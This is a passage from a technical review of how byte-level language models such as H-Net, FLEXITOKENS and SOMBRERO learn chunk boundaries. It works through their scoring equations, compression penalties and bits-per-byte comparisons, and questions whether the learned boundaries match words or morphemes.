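| End to end | 1.080 (4.7) | 0.941 (2.6) | 1.281 (4.7) | 1.061 (4.3) |
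| Unigram tokenizer | 1.078 (5.0) | 0.937 (2.1) | 1.270 (1.9) | 1.058 (4.0) |
| Entropy spikes | 1.083 (4.1) | 0.949 (4.1) | 1.276 (3.6) | 1.072 (4.2) |
| Spaces | 1.077 (5.6) | 0.955 (7.9) | 1.284 (3.8) | 1.057 (4.4) |

All four methods gave better predictions than cutting at every fourth character, so the positions of the boundaries matter in this model. But copying the tokenizer's boundaries worked better than learning them end to end in all four languages, and in English and Vietnamese a simple rule based on spaces was slightly better still. In Finnish, where words are long, cutting only at spaces did worse than using no chunks.

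Nawrot and colleagues did not compare the end-to-end boundaries with gold boundaries, but the chunk lengths again limit how closely the two could match. In Finnish, the detector placed a boundary every 2.6 characters and spaces came every 7.9, so at least two thirds of its boundaries were inside words. In Hebrew, it placed fewer boundaries than there were spaces, so it missed at least 19% of the spaces. In Vietnamese, the two rates are nearly equal, so the boundaries could match the spaces almost perfectly, but the rates alone don't show whether they do.

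These differences come largely from the compression target, which is one chunk every 2.7 characters in Finnish and every 5 in the other languages. To meet that target exactly in Hebrew, a detector has to join some words.

The tokenizer version has a different limitation. Some of the tokenizer's cuts depend on later characters, which the detector can't see. Newer models also have this problem. *The Right Byte First* cites a version of H-Net that learns to copy the token starts of Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's tokenized models. That version's developers report that a model can't always predict these boundaries as it reads.

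Nawrot and colleagues also found training with the Gumbel-sigmoid less stable than copying the tokenizer, especially in Hebrew. Dauncey and Wattenhofer later retrained the end-to-end method on English web text, in a model of 147 million parameters, and compared it with evenly spaced boundaries. On held-out text, the learned boundaries scored 1.372 bits per byte and even spacing scored 1.376, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty of 0.003 in each figure. On four other benchmarks, the learned boundaries gave worse predictions than even spacing. The advantage that Nawrot and colleagues found therefore doesn't appear in every setting, perhaps because their text was simpler, with only lower-case letters and spaces in English.

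### From a fixed target to a permitted range

A single compression target works badly across scripts. *MAGNET* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 43-byte English sentence whose Telugu translation takes 148 bytes. With the same target for both, the Telugu version gets more than three times as many chunks. *MAGNET* therefore uses a separate boundary detector and target for each script. To aim for word-sized chunks, it sets the targets to 1/5 for English, 1/10 for Russian and 1/20 for Telugu, because words in these languages average about 5, 10 and 20 bytes.

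Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar (2025), in *FLEXITOKENS*, kept the Gumbel-sigmoid but replaced the fixed target with a permitted range. They first tried penalizing every boundary without setting a minimum, and the detector soon stopped marking any. Their final penalty has an upper limit α and a lower limit β on the share of positions marked as boundaries:

penalty = max(k/N − α, 0) + max(β − k/N, 0)

In English, α is 0.333 and β is about 0.264, which permits an average of one boundary every 3.0 to 3.8 bytes. For a text of 36 bytes, the two kinds of penalty compare as follows, with α = 1/3 in both:

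| Boundaries | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 39.6 |
| Permitted range | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The sizes aren't comparable, because a model can give each penalty a different weight. The important difference is that the new penalty is flat between 10 and 12 boundaries, so within that range only the prediction loss affects the number of boundaries. The limits for the other languages come from translated sentences, which show how many bytes each language needs for the same content. One detector with a different range for each language worked as well as separate detectors.

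Owodunni and colleagues trained models with up to 388 million parameters on English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian, Hindi and Telugu. They also trained H-Net with its original penalty and with their new one. Both versions averaged 0.89 bits per byte, but the new penalty raised the average chunk length from 5.6 to 6.3 bytes, so the model used about a tenth fewer boundaries without predicting any worse. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* builds on this design, including the Gumbel-sigmoid.

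Owodunni and colleagues use the looser penalty to let chunks adapt when a model trains on new material, and they describe the resulting chunks as semantically meaningful. But they did not measure agreement with morphemes, and their examples are mixed. In one English sentence of 12 words, their model finds all 11 boundaries between words but also splits five of the words: infl|uenz|a, pneu|m|onia, m|ajor, m|or|tality and childr|en.

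None of the eight cuts inside words matches a usual morpheme boundary, although childr|en is only one letter off child|ren. The model leaves "causes" and "identified" whole, so it misses the common suffixes -s and -ed. Scored against word boundaries, the model's cuts in this sentence have a recall of 1, a precision of 11/19 and an F1 of 0.73.

The permitted range makes some cuts inside words almost unavoidable. If English has one word per six bytes, even an average chunk of 3.8 bytes, the longest permitted, puts more than a third of the boundaries inside words. A detector could place these cuts between morphemes, but nothing in the penalty favours putting them there.

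The benchmark results don't show that the chunks are meaningful either. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model with flexible boundaries averaged 66.3% across six languages, compared with 65.4% for byte-pair encoding and 66.0% for a model that cut text into blocks of equal size. On finding names in text, the equal blocks scored slightly higher than the flexible boundaries, 66.8 to 66.6. Most of the improvement over byte-pair encoding on these two tests therefore doesn't depend on where the boundaries fall.

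## H-Net and the boundaries it learns

H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also makes a yes-or-no decision at each byte, but it adds no random noise to its scores. Instead, the score behind each decision also affects how strongly the backbone's output counts later in the model, which lets prediction errors correct the boundary detector.

### Scoring and selecting boundaries

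H-Net's encoder has four Mamba-2 layers, a kind of recurrent layer that reads the bytes in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. It produces one vector per byte. The detector multiplies each vector by two trained matrices, which gives a vector q for comparing the byte with the one before it and a vector k for comparing it with the one after. It then computes

similarity = (q of this byte · k of the previous byte) / (product of their lengths)

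p = (1 − similarity) / 2

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The detector marks a boundary if p is at least 0.5, which happens when the similarity is 0 or less. For example, a similarity of −0.4 gives p = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. The first byte of a text always counts as a boundary.

Here are invented figures for a model that has read "kept" and continues with " reaping":

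| Byte | space | r | e | a | p | i | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to previous byte | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Only the space gets a boundary. If the similarity at "i" were lower by 0.1, the detector would also divide reap|ing.

The model now keeps the encoder's vector at the space and drops the other seven. The encoder computed that vector before reading any of "reaping", so the vector can only summarise "kept" and the text before it. The backbone processes this summary, and the result helps the decoder predict "reaping". Neitemeier and colleagues point out that the model still predicts the space itself from the previous word's chunk. The vector that enters the backbone at the start of a word therefore helps the model predict that word but does not record its spelling.

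Hwang and colleagues also tried combining all the vectors in a chunk by averaging them, taking their maximum, or using attention. None of these methods predicted text noticeably better than keeping a single vector.

The cosine score is based on Hwang and colleagues' expectation that meaningful boundaries lie where the context changes, and that neighbouring vectors differ there. They call this an inductive bias, a preference built into the model's design before training. It is a mild form of help, because the score contains no information about any language.

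The assumption is also weaker than it looks because the two matrices are trained. Suppose they make every q and k equal to (1, 0), except that q is (−1, 0) at a space. The similarity is then −1 at every space and 1 everywhere else, so the detector marks exactly the spaces. H-Net can therefore learn a rule that depends on a single byte value, so a low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the topic, grammar or meaning has changed.

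### How prediction errors reach the detector

After the backbone has run, H-Net smooths its outputs. Each chunk gets a mixture of its own output and the smoothed output of the chunk before it:

smoothed output = p × new output + (1 − p) × previous smoothed output

Suppose each output is one number. If the previous smoothed output is 2, the new output is 6 and p is 0.7, the result is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Raising p to 0.71 would raise the result to 4.84. The boundary remains in both cases, but the small change in p now has a small effect on the prediction, so gradient training can adjust p in the direction that improves the prediction. If p is close to 1, the new output passes through almost unchanged. If p is close to 0.5, only about half of the result comes from the new chunk, which limits the damage from a badly placed boundary.

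Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a figure of the phrase "new product!". The ideal division is pro|duct, but an uncertain extra boundary splits off "du", and smoothing blends that chunk with the one before it. The figure illustrates the design rather than showing a trained model's output, so it isn't evidence that H-Net finds morphemes. The division pro|duct is also debatable, since it comes from the word's Latin origin and many English speakers would not recognise "-duct" as a meaningful part.

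Next, the model copies each smoothed output to all the bytes of its chunk and multiplies each copy by a confidence weight. The weight is p at a boundary and 1 − p elsewhere, so it is 0.7 at the space in the example and 0.6 at the "r". H-Net uses the straight-through estimator, which replaces the weight with 1 in the forward pass but uses the original weight to compute gradients. If a larger copy of the backbone's output would improve the prediction at "r", training raises the weight there by lowering p, which strengthens the detector's prediction that "r" is not a boundary.

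At a byte without a boundary, this signal measures whether the existing chunk's output is useful, not whether starting a new chunk there would improve prediction. The model never tries starting one there, whereas a model with random noise sometimes does. New boundaries can still appear because all positions share the same encoder and matrices, so a change that helps at one byte can push p above 0.5 at another.

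Hwang and colleagues removed or replaced these parts one at a time in a model with two levels of chunking. Without smoothing, the number of boundaries fluctuated severely during training and prediction became much worse. Removing the straight-through estimator did less harm, as did replacing the cosine score with one computed from each vector separately. These results support their claim about stable training. They also write that the cosine score helps the model identify natural linguistic boundaries, but the experiment did not test this because it measured only bits per byte and the number of boundaries.

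### The ratio loss

H-Net's compression target is a penalty called the ratio loss. If N is the desired number of bytes per chunk, F the share of bytes that the detector marks and G the average of p over all bytes, then

ratio loss = N / (N − 1) × [(N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)]

With N = 6 and F = G = 1/6, this is 6/5 × (5/36 + 25/36) = 1. As long as F and G are equal, 1 is the lowest possible value:

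| Bytes per chunk | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio loss for N = 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.015 | 1 | 1.05 |

Only G has a useful gradient, since F counts yes-or-no decisions. When the detector marks more than one byte in six, the penalty pushes p down by the same amount at every byte, and when it marks fewer, the penalty pushes p up. The penalty therefore controls how many boundaries there are but not where they go.

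The penalty is also small near its target. Hwang and colleagues multiply it by 0.03 before adding it to the prediction loss, so averaging 4.7 bytes per chunk instead of 6 adds only about 0.0005 to the total. A very small improvement in prediction is enough to offset that, which probably explains why their larger one-level model settled at 4.7 bytes despite a target of 6.

The target matters when judging how much the model discovered. Cutting English at spaces and punctuation produces chunks averaging 6.0 bytes on the same data, so a target of 6 comes close to giving the model the number of words.

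The number of boundaries depends on the type of layers in the encoder and decoder as well as on the target. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the Mamba-2 layers there with Transformer layers and kept the same target, the model marked more bytes as boundaries and predicted worse.

### Adding a second level

The backbone of an H-Net can be another H-Net. In the two-level version, a second encoder and detector process the vectors that the first detector keeps, and only the vectors that both detectors keep reach the innermost network. The second detector can therefore remove boundaries but cannot add any. If the first detector doesn't mark the space before "reaping", no larger chunk can start there.

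The target at each level is a threefold reduction, which would give 3 × 3 = 9 bytes per innermost chunk, but the larger English model ended up at 6.9. Goomba Lab's *H-Nets*, a blog post from the research group behind the model, reports an almost threefold reduction at the first level.

### The boundaries that Hwang and colleagues displayed

Hwang and colleagues show the boundaries that both versions place in one passage of technical English, 34 words and 229 characters long. The one-level model places boundaries mostly at spaces and similar characters. They take this as evidence that the model has learned to treat words as natural units, and that the older method of splitting text at spaces was a good choice.

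The chunk lengths show that the learned boundaries can't all be at spaces. If the rule for spaces and punctuation gives 6.0 bytes per chunk and the learned boundaries give 4.7, at least 22% of the learned boundaries are at positions the rule doesn't mark. Even if the detector finds every position the rule marks, its boundary F1 against the rule can be at most 0.88.

In the two-level model, the first detector marks spaces and also the first few letters of words. Hwang and colleagues explain that the rest of a word is easy to predict once its beginning is known. The target compression rate also contributes, because a detector that keeps slightly more than one byte in three has to mark about twice as many positions as there are spaces and punctuation marks, so about half of its boundaries must fall elsewhere.

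The second detector produces longer chunks, many of them whole words. It also joins some words, including "the backbone" and "such as", and keeps the list number "(ii)" together. These groups are reasonable but can't be typical, because the average chunk is 6.9 bytes, only 15% longer than the average stretch between spaces or punctuation marks. Most chunks must therefore be about the size of a word or smaller.

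Hwang and colleagues then deleted eight spaces from the continuation of the passage, producing strings such as "memoryscales" and "onlyconstant". They report that the one-level model often still put a boundary between the two words, so it can't be relying on the space byte alone. Seven of the eight places also have no punctuation mark that could signal a boundary.

The model may have marked this boundary without recognising the second word. H-Net trained on text with normal spacing, where "memory" is usually followed by a space or punctuation. An "s" in that position is unexpected, and a detector that responds to unexpected bytes would mark a boundary near it without identifying "scales". Goomba Lab's post describes models of this type as cutting at surprising tokens. Hahn and Baroni's experiment was a harder test, because their networks never saw a space during training.

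All of this evidence is visual, and Hwang and colleagues give no precision, recall or F1 for any of the boundaries. A different passage can leave a different impression. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows the chunks of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with H-Net's usual fixed target. That model divides "checking" after "ch", puts "ecking" in the same chunk as "the", and splits "model" across three chunks. The paper uses this example to make a new method look better, so the example is no more representative than the passage with "the backbone". Later researchers computed scores, which range from below 0.1 on MorphScore to an F1 of 0.684 for morpheme boundaries in *H-Net++*.

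Goomba Lab's post is more cautious than the paper. It says the goal of H-Net is to compress text into units of meaning, but that it is "currently not known" how far the model achieves this.

### What the detector can learn from labels

One experiment does measure boundary accuracy, but with supervision. Hwang and colleagues kept the backbone of Llama 3.2 3B fixed and trained a new encoder, detector and decoder around it. An additional loss taught the detector to mark the first byte of every Llama token, which it did with an accuracy above 99.5%.

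Accuracy overstates performance here because most bytes are not boundaries. If tokens average 4.6 bytes, as they do with GPT-2's tokenizer on similar text, a detector that marked no boundaries would be right 78% of the time, and one that cut only at spaces would be right just under 95% of the time. But an error rate below 0.5% corresponds to an F1 of about 0.99, so the detector must have learned many boundaries inside words.

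Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the tokenizer's cuts can depend on letters that the detector hasn't read yet. For example, Llama's tokenizer divides "distill" into dist|ill but keeps "distinct" whole.

The cosine score can therefore mark positions inside words very accurately when it is trained on labeled positions. If the unsupervised version puts few boundaries between morphemes, the form of the score is unlikely to be the cause, and the training signal is a more plausible one.

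### Learned boundaries compared with a rule for spaces

The most useful test of H-Net's boundaries replaces them with a simple rule that Slagle (2024) proposed for byte-level models in *SpaceByte*. A byte is "spacelike" if it is not a letter, a digit or a continuation byte (any byte after the first in a multi-byte character). The model runs its large layers after every spacelike byte that doesn't directly follow another one. In English, this is usually just before the first letter of a word, which Slagle expected to be the hardest to predict.

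Slagle also trained the same model with evenly spaced boundaries at about the same average distance. With equal training computation, these were the results in bits per byte:

| Boundaries | English books | Scientific papers | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.112 | 0.804 | 0.552 |
| After spacelike bytes | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

Moving the boundaries to the edges of words, while keeping about the same number of them, lowered bits per byte by 7 to 9%. This is good evidence that word boundaries help a model predict English, whether the model learns them or a person supplies them.

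Hwang and colleagues built a version of H-Net that uses Slagle's rule in place of the trained detector. They trained it on the same English web text as the other models and adjusted the number of layers so that all the models needed nearly the same computation per byte. These are the results at the larger of their two sizes, where the computation matches that of a tokenized Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters:

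| Boundaries | Bytes per chunk | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokenizer | 4.6 | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| Spacelike rule | 6.0 | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| Learned, one level | 4.7 | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| Learned, two levels | 6.9 | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2% |

At the larger size, the one-level model and the rule-based version were practically tied, at 0.728 and 0.726. At the smaller size, both scored 0.755, the tokenized Transformer scored 0.756, and a version with a boundary every six bytes scored 0.780. Hwang and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the learned boundaries improve on the rule. At the larger size, the learned version did overtake the tokenized Transformer sooner, after 100 billion bytes of training compared with 200 billion for the rule-based version, but this advantage had disappeared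 by the end.

A difference of 0.002 is too small to interpret without repeated training runs, which Hwang and colleagues don't report. Dauncey and Wattenhofer gave an uncertainty of 0.003 for similar figures in their own experiment. The learned boundaries didn't do better on the benchmarks either. When Hwang and colleagues damaged the text of one benchmark, for example by dropping characters or capitalising letters at random, the learned version averaged 38.6% and the rule 39.8%. Both were well above the tokenized Transformer's 32.3%.

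The simplest explanation for the tie is that the detector learned something close to the rule, as the displayed passage suggests. If so, the training result is impressive, because H-Net started without any information about which byte is a space and found boundaries about as useful as those a person would choose. But the result gives no reason to think that the model's other boundaries, inside words, correspond to morphemes or help it predict English.

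Other explanations are possible because the two models differ in more than where they place boundaries. The learned version produces 28% more chunks, so it runs its backbone more often. To keep the computation equal, Hwang and colleagues gave it 24 backbone layers instead of 31. Its boundaries could have been placed well enough to make up for the smaller backbone, or they could have been placed worse but helped by being more frequent. Choosing a target that produced 6.0 bytes per chunk would remove the difference in chunk count.

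The exact positions may also matter little for prediction, as long as most words get a boundary near their start. Kádár and colleagues found that similar models could predict text equally well with very different boundaries, so equal bits per byte can't show that two sets of boundaries agree. Computing the F1 between H-Net's boundaries and the rule's would measure their agreement directly, without linguistic annotation.

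The two-level model is clearly better than the model that uses the spacelike rule, by 0.011 bits per byte with the same number of parameters, but it also has an extra encoder and decoder between the bytes and the backbone. Hwang and colleagues did not train a two-level model with the spacelike rule at the first level and evenly spaced boundaries at the second. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from grouping the right words and how much from having another level.

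The H-Net researchers also left out a comparison with the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy rule because they considered it too complicated to set up. It is therefore still unclear whether H-Net's detector does more than track how hard the text is to predict.

### Chinese and program code

Chinese is a better test of whether H-Net can find boundaries that the text doesn't mark, because it has no spaces between words. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on Chinese web text, again with roughly equal computation. They tested them on XWinograd, a set of questions about which of two things a pronoun refers to, where guessing scores about 50%:

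| Boundaries | Bytes per chunk | Backbone layers | Bits per byte | XWinograd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 tokenizer | 3.62 | 15 | 0.7404 | 59.9% |
| Spacelike rule | 3.38 | 19 | 0.7478 | 62.9% |
| Learned, two levels | 5.81 | 30 | 0.7032 | 66.3% |

In Chinese, H-Net's advantage over the rule is 0.045 bits per byte, about four times as large as in English, but the rule is also a much weaker baseline. The first byte of a Chinese character counts as spacelike and the other two don't, so the rule marks a boundary at every character, whether or not a word begins there. A model using the rule therefore behaves more like a character-level model than a word-level one.

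The rule's short chunks also make its backbone run more often, so with the available computation it could have only 19 layers, compared with 30 for H-Net. Some of H-Net's advantage may come from this deeper backbone and from its second level of chunking. Comparing H-Net with a model that cut Chinese into two-character blocks and had an equally deep backbone would show how much the learned positions contribute. Hwang and colleagues included neither such a model nor a one-level H-Net.

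On program code, the two-level H-Net had almost no advantage over the spacelike rule, scoring 0.3161 bits per byte against 0.3163. A tokenized Transformer scored 0.3376. Code is full of spaces, brackets and other symbols that mark its parts. Together with the English and Chinese results, this suggests that learning the boundaries helps most where no simple rule is available. Goomba Lab expects the same for other languages without clear markers.

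Hwang and colleagues do not measure how well H-Net's boundaries match Chinese words. They report bits per byte and XWinograd accuracy, but no F1 against a standard such as the Peking University corpus, and they show no Chinese chunks. At three bytes per character, the average chunk of 5.81 bytes is about 1.9 characters, and words average 1.59 characters in the Chinese corpus that Downey and colleagues used. H-Net's published results are compatible both with cutting between characters at random and with putting every boundary at the edge of a word. If words in the web text are of similar length, the boundary F1 at H-Net's rate would be about 0.57 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

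## How compression rate, training method and prediction difficulty move the boundaries

H-Net's training never compares predictions made with and without a boundary at a given byte. Other training methods do, and they can produce different boundaries from the same data. A different compression target or a small change in how the model smooths the backbone's output can also change the boundaries.

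### Learning from sampled boundaries

Dauncey and Wattenhofer took their training method from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the ones with good results more likely. Their detector assigns each byte a boundary probability p, then randomly decides whether to start a chunk there, with probability p of doing so. If the predictions that follow are good, training makes the same decision more likely. This method uses a score-function estimate, the noisy but unbiased alternative to the straight-through estimator.

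This example of one update uses invented figures. The model has read "kept" and a space. At the space, p is 0.2 and the coin toss gives a boundary. The text continues with "reaping".

1. The model predicts each byte twice, once in the normal way and once directly from the encoder's vectors, without the backbone. The reward for a byte is the number of bits by which the normal prediction is better. Suppose this is 1 bit at "r", 0.5 bits at "e" and at "a", and 0 after that.
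2. Training adds up the rewards, multiplying by 0.99 for each further byte: 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 = 1.99 bits.
3. It subtracts the average total at the same position across the batch of texts. If that average is 1.5 bits, the advantage is 0.49.
4. With a learning rate of 1, the detector's score at the space rises by 0.49 × (1 − p) = 0.39. If the toss had given no boundary, the same advantage would have lowered the score by 0.49 × p = 0.10.

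Over many tosses, the score changes on average by p × (1 − p) × (advantage with a boundary − advantage without one), so it moves towards whichever option works better. In the earlier example, where the straight-through estimator wrongly lowered the score of a useful boundary, a score-function update would raise that score by 0.24 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.14 on average.

The disadvantage is noise, because a single round of coin tosses places about 800 boundaries in a training text of 4,096 bytes, and each reward depends on many of them. Dauncey and Wattenhofer found the plain version of the method too noisy to learn efficiently, so they added the comparison with the encoder, the discount and the batch average. The comparison removes much of the variation caused by differences in text difficulty. The discount halves the weight of a reward 69 bytes away, but it also brings back some bias, because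 a boundary that mainly helps a prediction several hundred bytes later gets almost no credit.

The method still needs a compression target. Training raises or lowers every score by the same amount whenever the average boundary probability drifts from the target.

### Five sources of boundaries at the same rate

Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained models of 147 million parameters on 6 billion bytes of English web text, with a target of one boundary per five bytes. They compared their method with even spacing, Dynamic Token Pooling, H-Net's detector and the boundaries of a byte-pair tokenizer. These are the results in bits per byte, on held-out web text (FineWeb), the last words of passages (LAMBADA) and the answers to school science questions (ARC-Easy):

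| Boundaries | Bytes marked | FineWeb | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 20.0% | 1.376 | 1.926 | 1.974 |
| Dynamic Token Pooling | 20.0% | 1.372 | 1.956 | 2.011 |
| H-Net | 20.6% | 1.386 | 2.130 | 2.000 |
| Tokenizer | 20.7% | 1.299 | 1.645 | 2.084 |
| Score function | 20.4% | 1.297 | 1.737 | 2.016 |
| Score function, simpler detector | – | 1.280 | 1.584 | 1.987 |

On FineWeb, the score-function boundaries lowered bits per byte by 6% compared with evenly spaced boundaries at almost the same compression rate, so their positions clearly helped. The two straight-through methods gained little or nothing from choosing where to put boundaries. On ARC-Easy, though, even spacing did best and the tokenizer's boundaries did worst.

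The tie between the tokenizer and the learned boundaries is less informative than it looks. A tokenizer's cuts can depend on later letters, so a cut after "token" in "tokenization" would reveal that the next letter isn't "s". To prevent this, Dauncey and Wattenhofer moved every tokenizer boundary one byte to the right. At the end of a word, the boundary then falls on the space, which is a good place to run the backbone before predicting the next word. Inside "tokenization", it falls on the "i", after the hard prediction. Without this shift, which a left-to-right model can't avoid, the tokenizer's cuts inside words might have been more useful.

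The simpler detector takes only the encoder's vector as input, while the full one also takes its own last seven decisions. The full detector could match the simpler one by learning to ignore those decisions, yet it scored 0.017 worse on FineWeb, more than five times the standard error of 0.003. Scores may therefore vary between training runs by more than the standard errors, and a gap of 0.002 between the learned and tokenizer boundaries is little evidence that either is better.

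Dauncey and Wattenhofer say their boundaries align closely with "semantic boundaries", but they judged this from coloured samples of text and did not compute an F1 score. The boundaries settled after about a tenth of training.

They also trained 90-million-parameter models on Python code, where their method scored 0.568 bits per byte and H-Net 0.769. The learned boundaries often fell at the start of module names. But the model used little computation on the Apache License, a legal notice that recurs throughout the training data. A word-boundary detector would still mark boundaries in the notice, since it is ordinary English, but a method that places boundaries where the backbone is useful can skip text the model has memorized.

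### How the target changes what a detector finds

In a separate experiment, Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained three small models, of 20 to 40 million parameters, with targets of one boundary every two, four and six bytes. The backbones had two, four and six layers respectively, which kept computation equal across the models.

With a target of one in four or one in six, the models put boundaries at spaces and also divided some longer words. With one in two, the model cut the text almost exactly every two bytes, with extra boundaries at full stops. If English has one word per six bytes, these are the best possible boundary F1 scores for words at each rate, along with the scores from guessing:

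| Boundary rate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| F1 from guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The model with the target of one in two had enough boundaries to mark every word start, with two left over for each word. But its regular cuts hit only about half of the word starts, which gives an F1 near the guessing level of 0.25. An advantage of regular spacing is that no byte is more than one step away from a new backbone output. The design also made regular spacing easy to learn, because Dauncey and Wattenhofer gave the detector its earlier decisions as input for that purpose. H-Net's detector has no such input.

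This model also predicted text best of the three. Larger models predict better with longer chunks. Neitemeier and colleagues tried targets of four, five, six and seven bytes per chunk in models of 0.66 to 1.52 billion parameters, again with equal computation. Prediction improved as chunks grew beyond the 4.6 bytes of a typical tokenizer. The most useful chunk length therefore depends on the model and need not match the length of an English word.

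Changing the target chunk length doesn't always change the actual length by the same amount. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, researchers at Fujitsu trained H-Nets of 350 million parameters with targets of seven, eight and nine bytes. The chunks averaged only 5.11, 5.42 and 5.68 bytes, and all the models scored about 0.828 bits per byte.

### Boundary enrichment

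Like the designers of the Byte Latent Transformer, Neitemeier and colleagues want a model to run its backbone where the next byte is hard to predict. Their measure of this, boundary enrichment, is the average next-byte surprisal at chunk starts divided by the average at all positions. A value of 1 means that boundaries don't favour hard bytes. These figures extend the earlier example of "farmers kept", with a space before each word:

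| Byte just read | space | f | a | r | m | e | r | s | space | k | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the next byte (bits) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average is 26/12 = 2.17 bits. A detector that marks the two spaces has an enrichment of 5/2.17 = 2.3. One that marks the "f" and the "k" has an enrichment of 3/2.17 = 1.4, although it finds the same two words. Enrichment therefore measures how well boundaries are timed for predicting the next byte, and a low value doesn't mean the detector misses words.

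This explains why enrichment was only 1.19 when Neitemeier and colleagues trained an H-Net of about 1 billion parameters on English, German, code and mathematics. In the sentences they display, H-Net tends to start a chunk at the first letter of a word, so the new backbone output can help predict the second letter but not the first. They call this counterintuitive. One possible benefit is that the backbone can use the first letter when it helps predict the rest of the word.

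### SOMBRERO

SOMBRERO, the model that Neitemeier and colleagues built from H-Net, changes the smoothing step. H-Net blends the outputs of neighbouring chunks and then copies the result to every byte. SOMBRERO copies first and then blends at every byte:

smoothed output = c × copied output + (1 − c) × smoothed output at the previous byte

The confidence c is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the earlier H-Net example, the old output was 2, the new one was 6, and p was 0.7 at the space, 0.4 at the "r" and 0.2 at the "e". H-Net gives all three bytes 4.8. SOMBRERO gives the space 4.8, the "r" 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 5.52, and the "e" 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5.52 = 5.90. Every p now affects the smoothing, so training also gets a signal from p at bytes without a boundary.

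Neitemeier and colleagues also added a loss that pulls boundaries towards hard bytes. If P is the probability that the model gave to the byte that came next, the loss is

(1 − P − p)²

The loss pulls p towards 0.97 when the next byte has P = 1/32, and towards 0 when the model was nearly certain of that byte. A boundary that improves the prediction raises P, and the loss then pulls p down again. The loss favours the positions that an entropy rule would choose, although it contains no information about words.

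They made these changes one at a time, keeping the average chunk close to five bytes. The last two rows show larger models with a target of 4.6 bytes:

| Model | Bits per byte | Boundary enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced boundaries | 0.8893 | 1.001 |
| H-Net | 0.6701 | 1.19 |
| H-Net with byte-level smoothing | 0.6571 | 2.612 |
| Same, without confidence weights in the decoder input | 0.6571 | 2.81 |
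| Same, with a sigmoid score instead of cosine similarity | 0.6578 | 2.606 |
| Same, with the new loss (SOMBRERO) | 0.6568 | 3.035 |
| H-Net with only the new loss added | 0.6640 | 2.774 |
| H-Net, 2.19 billion parameters | 0.6126 | 1.998 |
| SOMBRERO, 2.19 billion parameters | 0.6128 | 3.133 |

Most of the change in enrichment came from byte-level smoothing. Smoothing moved the boundaries by changing how training signals reach the detector, although it doesn't explicitly train the detector to select bytes that are hard to predict.

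Adding the new loss to an unmodified H-Net raised enrichment from 1.19 to 2.774 and lowered bits per byte by 0.006. But enrichment and prediction don't always improve together. The last step towards SOMBRERO raised enrichment from 2.606 to 3.035 but lowered bits per byte by only 0.001. At 2.19 billion parameters, SOMBRERO had much higher enrichment than H-Net, but the two models predicted text equally well. H-Net's average benchmark accuracy was slightly higher, at 47.3% against 46.3%. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that larger encoders and decoders can handle more of the hard bytes themselves, so the exact position of the boundaries matters less.

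Replacing the cosine score also tests the claim by Hwang and colleagues that this score helps H-Net find natural linguistic boundaries. Neitemeier and colleagues suggest a simpler reason the score helps, which is that it keeps the detector from learning bad patterns early in training. The cosine similarity of two high-dimensional vectors is usually close to 0 at the start, so the boundary probability p stays near 0.5 until the encoder has learned something useful.

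They tested the idea on artificial sequences with known change points, repeating each run 25 times. With H-Net's smoothing, a sigmoid detector at first placed far too few boundaries, unlike the cosine detector. With byte-level smoothing, the sigmoid detector did better than the cosine one. In the language models, switching to a sigmoid increased bits per byte by only 0.0007. The cosine score therefore seems to help mainly by stabilising training, and a detector can find hard-to-predict bytes without it.

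Neitemeier and colleagues show where SOMBRERO places boundaries in short artificial strings. When "123456789" repeats, the model soon stops placing boundaries inside the sequence, but it places one where a repetition leaves out the "2". It also places a boundary at the second character of every text, whatever that character is. This behavior is more consistent with detecting surprising positions than with detecting linguistic units.

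### Why H-Nets from different laboratories disagree

Several groups have now trained H-Nets, and their boundaries differ:

| Study | Parameters | Training text | Weight of ratio loss | Target and actual bytes per chunk | Reported boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | English web | 0.03 | 6, 4.7 | Mostly at spaces |
| *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* | 1.3 billion | English web | 0.03 | 6, 4.35 | Some inside words |
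| Neitemeier and colleagues | 0.98 billion | English, German, code, mathematics | 1.0 | 5, 4.98 | Often at first letters |
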